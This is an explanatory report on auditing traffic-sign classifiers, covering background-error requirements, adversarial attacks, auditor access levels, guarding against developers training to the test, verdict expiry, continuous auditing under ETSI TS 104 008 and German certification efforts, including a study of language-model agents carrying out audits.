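Context can also help with signs that are hard to read. Suppose dirt hides half of a triangular sign, so that it could equally be a warning about wildlife or about children. If nine out of ten such signs in woodland are wildlife warnings, a classifier that takes the trees into account will be right 90% of the time instead of 50%. But all its errors will be warnings about children that it misreads as wildlife warnings, in places where drivers don't expect children and the warning matters most. It would be safer to report that the sign is unreadable.

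Context helps a classifier very little when signs are clearly visible. In matching surroundings, networks that Sielemann and colleagues trained on matching surroundings did better than networks trained on random ones. The difference was statistically significant but never exceeded 0.04 percentage points. Limiting background use therefore hardly reduces a sign classifier's everyday accuracy.

Limiting the use of the background can do far more harm in other applications. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method that makes CLIP, a general-purpose model for images and text, ignore backgrounds. The model became better at recognising birds but lost most of its ability to recognise scenes. That would be unacceptable in a system that also has to judge whether the car is in a town or on a motorway. An object's meaning can also depend on its surroundings. In Germany, a small plate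 below a speed limit sign may restrict the limit to wet roads or to certain hours. If a classifier has to read such plates, they belong inside the mask.

A developer whose classifier fails can use a well-tested remedy, which is to train it on objects with random backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues did this, their network's accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 percentage points, but its accuracy on the original photographs fell. *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (2020) goes further and trains a sign classifier from a single official pictogram per class, so no real street can influence it. The minimum accuracy required on unaltered images ensures that neither remedy lowers that accuracy too far.

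### The completed background requirement

The requirement should limit background errors, which are simple to count. A background error is a sign that the classifier reads correctly only in matching surroundings. Suppose a tester puts 1,000 signs in front of both matching and non-matching surroundings, and the classifier reads 9 correctly only in the matching surroundings and 4 correctly only in the non-matching ones. The 9 signs are background errors, a rate of 0.9%, and the BG-gap is (9 − 4)/1,000, or 0.5 percentage points. The background error rate can never be lower than the BG-gap, so limiting the error rate also limits the gap. Each sign either produces a background error or doesn't, so the same one-sided binomial test as before can be used.

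> Release 4.1 of the traffic-sign classifier, including its cropping, resizing and normalisation code, makes background errors on fewer than 1% of signs overall and fewer than 5% in each of its 43 classes. The auditor uses the 8,600 unaltered photographs from the accuracy test, which show 200 physical signs per class. The tester cuts out each sign and makes two composites at the camera's full resolution. The first shows the sign in the surroundings of a different sign of the same class, and the second in the surroundings of a sign from another class, which the tester draws at random. A background error is a sign that the classifier labels correctly in the first composite and incorrectly in the second. All surroundings come from sign-free parts of recordings made on German public roads in dry daylight, and none of these recordings appears in the training data. The tester uses the same mask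 and blending for both composites. The classifier passes if it makes at most 70 background errors overall and at most 4 in any class. Both numbers are thresholds of one-sided binomial tests at the 5% level. The result is valid only if accuracy on the first set of composites is within 1 percentage point of accuracy on the original photographs. Otherwise, the tester improves the composites and repeats the test. The developer supplies a saliency map for every background error, but no limit applies to the maps. The vehicle maker's head of functional safety justifies every value in writing before the test.

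The 1% limit is based on what classifiers can achieve and on the harm that background errors do. In Sielemann and colleagues' experiments, random surroundings lowered no network's accuracy by more than 0.11 percentage points. A limit of 0.11% would be too strict, because real photographs are messier than rendered ones and some answers counted as background errors change by chance. A 1% limit allows for both, and a classifier with gaps close to the 6 to 14 points in the ImageNet-9 table would still fail.

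To estimate the harm, suppose a car passes 10,000 signs a year and 500 of them stand in surroundings that are unusual for their class. At a rate of 1%, the car misreads up to 5 of those 500 signs a year because of the background. The 1% limit is strict compared with the 98% accuracy threshold, which allows up to 200 errors a year, because a misleading background can cause the same error repeatedly, while ordinary errors are scattered. For example, a stop sign at temporary roadworks that confuses the classifier can confuse every passing car that uses the same software.

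The class limit is looser because a stricter limit, tested on 200 signs, would fail many good classifiers. It is needed because reliance on the background tends to vary between classes. Moayeri and colleagues found that sensitivity to the background depended strongly on the class of the object, though less so in some newer network designs. A sign that always appears in the same kind of place is the most likely to cause problems. A developer should aim well below both limits. A classifier with a true rate of 0.5% in every class would almost always meet the overall limit, but it would meet all 43 class limits only about 86% of the time. With a true rate of 0.3%, it would meet all 43 about 98% of the time.

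## Keeping the verdict valid: access, gaming and changed models

The requirements above assume that the auditor has the classifier's weights, its code and the records for its training images. They are also written for one release, 4.1. A developer may withhold the weights, prepare only for the published test, or ship release 4.2 a month later. In each case the auditor could still report a pass, but the pass would mean much less.

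### What each level of access supports

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so the tester needs the weights. A tester who can only query the model has to rely on methods such as Square Attack. In Croce and Hein's tests on three models for small colour photographs, Square Attack alone left accuracy 9.1, 7.8 and 1.9 points higher than the full AutoAttack package did. Because the gap varies by model, an auditor can't correct for missing gradients by subtracting a fixed number from the score.

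Testing through queries also takes a long time. At 5,000 queries per image, Square Attack may need 43 million queries for the 8,600 images in the completed requirement. A finished unit that answers 30 queries a second would take more than 16 days to answer them all.

The tester can instead train a substitute model and use its gradients to attack the real one. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) did this with tree-based medical models, which have no usable gradients of their own. Two of them had perfect scores under the attack, but Eniolade acknowledges that the test can't show whether they were robust or the substitute's gradients were useless against them.

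Even full access to the weights leaves gaps, because weights contain no record of where the training images came from. Owotogbe and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to code, documentation, data and the developer's internal test results.

| Access | What it adds for the sign classifier | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, final answer only | Tests of accuracy, rain and swapped backgrounds | Reliability in the tested conditions, but little about attacks |
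| Queries with scores | Square Attack | Resistance to an attacker with the same access and patience |
| Weights and gradients | PGD, the full AutoAttack package, saliency maps and proofs | Resistance to an attacker who knows the model |
| Code, data and documents | Checks that test images are independent, and a search for components that mask gradients | Confidence that the other results mean what they appear to mean |

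In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should get at least query access, because it exposes no trade secrets, costs little, and lets the auditor use the same test after the developer changes the training method. They add that the results are certain to describe the system itself. They accept that queries don't reveal whether the developers followed good practice and that some audits need more access, but they think many don't need access to the whole training process.

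Cen and Alur's case is convincing for the background test, which only counts wrong answers. It is much weaker for pixel attacks, because a developer who refuses white-box access faces a weaker attack and gets a higher score. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a legal presumption that one side has to overturn with evidence. The completed requirement starts from the presumption that the classifier is not good enough, so missing evidence should count against the developer. Without the weights, the auditor should give no verdict on pixel attacks, rather than a pass with a caveat.

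Query access is still useful to an auditor who has the weights, because the developer might supply a different network from the one in the car, by mistake or on purpose. To check, the auditor can buy a unit from a dealer, show it a few hundred images and compare its answers with those of the supplied network.

### Meeting the reasons for secrecy

Cen and Alur list trade secrets, privacy and security among the interests that limit access. All three apply to a sign classifier. A competitor could copy the weights, recordings made on public roads may show faces and number plates, and a leaked network would give real attackers the white-box access that is only hypothetical in the test.

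Testing on the developer's premises is the simplest way to keep the weights from leaving the building. But the developer must not see the auditor's images, or the images will be useless for later audits. The auditor can bring a computer that holds the images, run the model on it, and erase the weights before leaving.

A secure environment protects both sides by having the developer load the network, and the auditor load the images and attack code, onto a locked machine that releases only the results and a log. Some processors can also sign a statement of which program they ran. Both parties must agree in advance on what may leave the machine, because altered images and per-image scores reveal something about the network.

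Cryptography can replace part of the trust. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. If the developer gives the auditor the hash of the weights before the test, neither side can swap the network unnoticed. A zero-knowledge proof can also show that the network with that hash gave certain answers, without revealing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the network, which is a serious drawback when an attack runs the network thousands of times per image. The proof also shows only that the calculation was correct, not that the attack was strong.

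A signed test report from the developer is the cheapest option and the least convincing. The signature establishes who wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the developer tried hard to break the classifier. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

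### Evidence for a second auditor

A second auditor who starts from the same evidence should reach the same verdict. For the sign classifier, the first auditor should keep:

- the hashes of the weights and of the cropping, resizing and normalisation code
- a list of all training and test images, with the recording each came from
- the attack code, its version and every setting, including the defaults
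- the random seeds
- the software environment, the type of chip and the numerical precision
- the classifier's answer for each image before the attack and after each run, with the altered images.

Random seeds can affect an audit's verdict. In Eniolade's experiments, GPT-4.1 audited the same hospital model three times and scored it 56.48 once and 55.73 twice, on a scale from 0 to 100. With a pass mark of 56, the verdict would have depended on the run. The difference probably came from random choices in one of the four tests.

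The completed requirement limits this problem, because an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly in every run. Suppose the first auditor finds 6,095 correct images under attack, against a minimum of 6,091. A second auditor uses new seeds and causes the classifier to mislabel five of those images. Both results are valid, and together they leave 6,090 correct images, so the classifier fails. The altered images are enough to prove the failure, but confirming a pass requires repeating the attack.

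The developer should save these records automatically during training and testing. According to Verma and colleagues, many developers consider documentation time-consuming and optional, especially when working on several projects at once. Someone who reconstructs the list of training images a year later will probably get it wrong.

### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent could repeat an audit cheaply. In June 2026, Eniolade gave three language models, acting as agents, a trained medical classifier, patient data and a written audit specification. The agents had to program four tests themselves and then combine the results into one score. The tests were the gradient attack (FGSM, with a substitute model), a walk towards the decision boundary, a check of the predicted probabilities, and an attack to identify patients in the training data. Each agent audited each of six classifiers three times.

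| Agent | Fully correct audits | Cost of 18 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

An audit counted as fully correct if its total was within 5 points of a reference solution and each of its four parts was within 0.10. Claude took about 25 minutes to audit all six classifiers. GPT-4o's failures were mostly clerical. It ended five runs without writing a report, submitted one empty file, and once combined four acceptable results into a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84.

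The specification included pseudocode for every test, so the agents didn't have to decide how to attack. The agents that tried to break published defences in early 2025 did have to decide, which was much harder. Newer models would do better at both tasks. The classifiers were also small and simple compared with an image network.

The experiment also shows that an agent can carry out a questionable specification perfectly. The gradient attack counts for 35% of the total score, so a model with the worst possible result under that attack and perfect results elsewhere would score 65, which is enough for the verdict "conditional". The best-rated model scored 90 and earned the verdict "production", but 35 of those points came from an attack that may have failed. If the model's true result on that test were below 0.70 instead of 1, it would lose the "production" verdict. Any agent that did the arithmetic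 correctly would have reported the 90 without objection.

For the sign classifier, an agent might be most useful before the audit. The requirement's author can give it the draft requirement, a sample network and some images, and ask for a verdict. If three runs use three different pixel scales, the draft doesn't specify which scale to use.

### Training to the test

Training a network on images attacked at the audited budget is legitimate, because the requirement is supposed to encourage it. It becomes a problem when the network improves only on the published test.

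Eniolade's three models for predicting deaths in intensive care show how this can look. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Preparation | Gradient attack | Boundary walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 0.767 | 0.232 |
| Random forest | Adjusted probabilities | 0.324 | 0.416 |
| XGBoost | Training on inputs altered by the gradient attack | 1.000 | 0.440 |

XGBoost has a perfect score against the gradient attack it trained on, so an audit that used only that attack would have rated it perfectly robust. In the boundary walk, however, it does barely better than a random forest with no training against attacks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the models also differ in design. The boundary walk is a rough measure too, since it moves toward the nearest example of the other class rather than the nearest weak point.

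The road-sign experiments from 2019 show the same pattern. The network trained with a budget of 8 grey levels lost most of its accuracy at twice that budget, and the one trained with a budget of 16 misread more than half of the stop signs that had stickers on them.

Testing under a different norm can also show that a network was prepared too narrowly. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change nine pixels by 24 levels in all three colours. These changes are far too small to turn one sign into another, but each is three times the largest used in L∞ training at 8 levels, so nobody should assume that the training covers them.

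### Keeping part of the test secret

Developers need to know the rules to design a product, and a company that fails an unannounced requirement has a fair complaint. Auditors therefore shouldn't try to prevent gaming by testing something the developer doesn't expect. Paul and Nandy also insist that every threshold in an audit be declared and justified, which rules out secret pass marks.

A compromise is to publish all the possible tests and keep the selection secret. The requirement could list ten variants, each with its budget and pass mark. They might include the L2 budget of 0.5, small rotations, uneven sunlight and several sticker designs. The auditor always runs the main test and adds three variants drawn at random. To prevent later changes, the auditor writes down the draw with a long random number and gives the developer the hash before seeing the classifier. (Without the random number,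 the developer could compute the hash of all 120 possible draws and find the right one.)

If a developer has prepared for only six of the ten variants, all three draws will fall among those six just 17% of the time. A developer who has neglected a single variant will escape detection 70% of the time. The method therefore usually catches narrow preparation but usually misses a single weakness, so a variant that matters for safety, such as stickers on stop signs, belongs in the main test.

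The draw also makes a good classifier slightly more likely to fail by chance. One with a 99% chance of passing each variant has about a 97% chance of passing all three. The variants are meant to catch a collapse in performance, so their pass marks should be modest.

The accuracy curve does not need to be kept secret. If accuracy drops steeply just beyond the binding budget, the developer should have to explain the drop, but the verdict is still based on the result at the binding budget.

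### When a pass expires

A verdict describes one system, one set of conditions and the attacks known at the time. Different changes undermine different parts of it.

| Change | What the old evidence no longer covers | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All measurements on the network | Everything, on fresh images |
| New cropping or normalisation code | All measurements, unless the network receives identical values | A comparison on the old images, then everything if they differ |
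| New camera | The test images and the noise measurement behind ε | New photographs, a new check of ε, then everything |
| New country | The population of signs | Everything, on signs from that country |
| Stronger published attack | Accuracy under attack | The new attack on the images that survived |

Using a traffic sign classifier in a new country can change its inputs more than expected. Swedish warning signs, for example, have a yellow background, while German ones have a white background.

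The last row takes the least work to deal with. Images that an earlier attack broke stay broken, so the tester only has to run the new attack on the images that no earlier attack broke. If 6,300 of the 8,600 images were left and the new attack breaks 210 of them, 6,090 remain. That is below the minimum of 6,091, so the classifier loses its pass. The auditor can reuse the old images because the developer finalized the network before anyone tested it on them, but a retrained network needs new ones. A valid proof of robustness holds against any new attack within its budget.

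The AI Act uses a looser trigger, under which a provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Paul and Nandy point out that many changes alter a system's behaviour without clearly meeting that test. They recommend comparing hashes with those from the last assessment and grading the response. In their scheme for generative AI, the lowest grade triggers an automatic robustness test within 4 hours, and the next adds a human review within 48 hours. Only a newly discovered capability triggers a full reassessment. A carmaker can be stricter because it can finish the tests before it sends out an update.

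Some changes come from outside the developer's company. Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed practitioners, who added one requirement on external components and suppliers that the literature review had missed. A camera manufacturer could change how its firmware sharpens images without changing any hash on the classifier's side. The audit record should therefore include the camera's firmware version.

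A clause for the sign classifier could read as follows, again with illustrative values:

The verdict covers the network, image-processing code and camera firmware whose hashes appear in the audit report, when used on German public roads. It lapses when any of these hashes changes, unless the auditor confirms that the network receives identical values and gives identical answers on all test images. It also lapses after 24 months. If a newly published attack lowers the public reference model's accuracy more than 1 percentage point below the AutoAttack result, the tester runs it within 60 days on every image the classifier still got right under the audit's attacks. The classifier keeps its pass only if it still meets all the original minimums.

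The 24-month limit covers slow changes that no hash can reveal, such as new sign designs and ageing cameras.

### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

A fixed expiry date still allows a system to get worse for up to two years. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification from the European telecommunications standards body, replaces the single audit with a repeating cycle.

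The organisation first lists the laws, standards and other rules that apply. It then translates them into measurements and thresholds that software can read, and the stakeholders approve this method. From then on, software collects evidence, compares it with the thresholds, reports whether the system still conforms, and checks in the next cycle whether any correction worked. A cycle can start with a planned event, such as a set date or an update, or with a warning sign, such as shifting data, falling performance or a security anomaly. The stakeholders have to approve the method again only if the system, its data or the rules change significantly.

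The provider can use the results for a self-assessment or give an outside body access to them through a secure interface. A certification body can also issue a "living certificate", which its own software renews or withdraws as new evidence arrives. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for judging it correctly.

This suits a sign classifier's accuracy quite well, because a fleet can report how often the camera disagrees with the map. It suits adversarial robustness less well, because logs from ordinary driving contain few or no attacks. The software therefore has to run an attack test in every cycle, and if it uses the same images each time, the developer will gradually fit the classifier to them. The provider also leads the work of translating rules into thresholds, so a poorly chosen ε would stay in place and the weekly reports would still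 be reassuring. Regular cycles detect decline well, but they don't replace an occasional audit with fresh images and a secret draw.

ETSI states that the AI Act does not mandate this method, though it expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment. As Paul and Nandy note, the specification is not itself a harmonised standard, so following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

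### How institutions organise audits now

BSI develops audit criteria, methods and tools that it aims to turn into norms and standards, according to von Twickel (2023). BSI's *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), written after a workshop with the TÜV association and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI, introduced the Certification Readiness Matrix, a method for assessing how auditable different uses of AI are and comparing them over time. The matrix can help an authority decide whether a certificate for sign classifiers is realistic yet, but it isn't a pass-or-fail test for products.

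Progress on vehicles is hard to see. The follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was due to finish in 2024, and the process guidelines that BSI sent to the UN working party may well be one of its results. BSI still seems not to have published the planned Technical Guideline for vehicles, since its later catalogues cover other fields or AI in general.

One of those catalogues covers finance, and usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* describes a companion for the federal administration. The finance criteria came from a BSI project called AICRIV Finance, according to *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a summary by the consultancy iason. They allow both self-assessment and external audits, and an initial questionnaire adapts the evaluation to the system. The catalogue is therefore unlikely to prescribe one budget or pass mark for every system, so a bank with a fraud detector should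 expect to justify its own numbers.

The same probably holds for A5, BSI's draft framework for auditing AI in general. According to usd, its first criteria form a baseline module that doesn't depend on the technology or application. The module has to cover chatbots as well as cameras, so a single ε would make no sense. The audit method follows C5, BSI's scheme for cloud services, and the international auditing standard ISAE 3000. These give auditors a familiar way to gather and report evidence, but the technical content of a robustness test has to come from elsewhere.

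*TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, a trade magazine report from November 2026, describes the German testing companies' first joint certification programme for AI, which starts regular operation in 2027. Customers can choose its three modules separately, and the amount of evidence depends on the use and the risk. The pilot partners were a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a provider in the care sector. In the accompanying survey, 55% of respondents trusted independent testing organisations to check AI reliably, and only 6% trusted the manufacturers.

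A voluntary certificate of this kind could cover a sign classifier years before a harmonised standard does. A carmaker that receives one from a supplier should ask for the robustness budget, the pass mark and the hash of the audited network, and check that the hash matches the software it is about to install.
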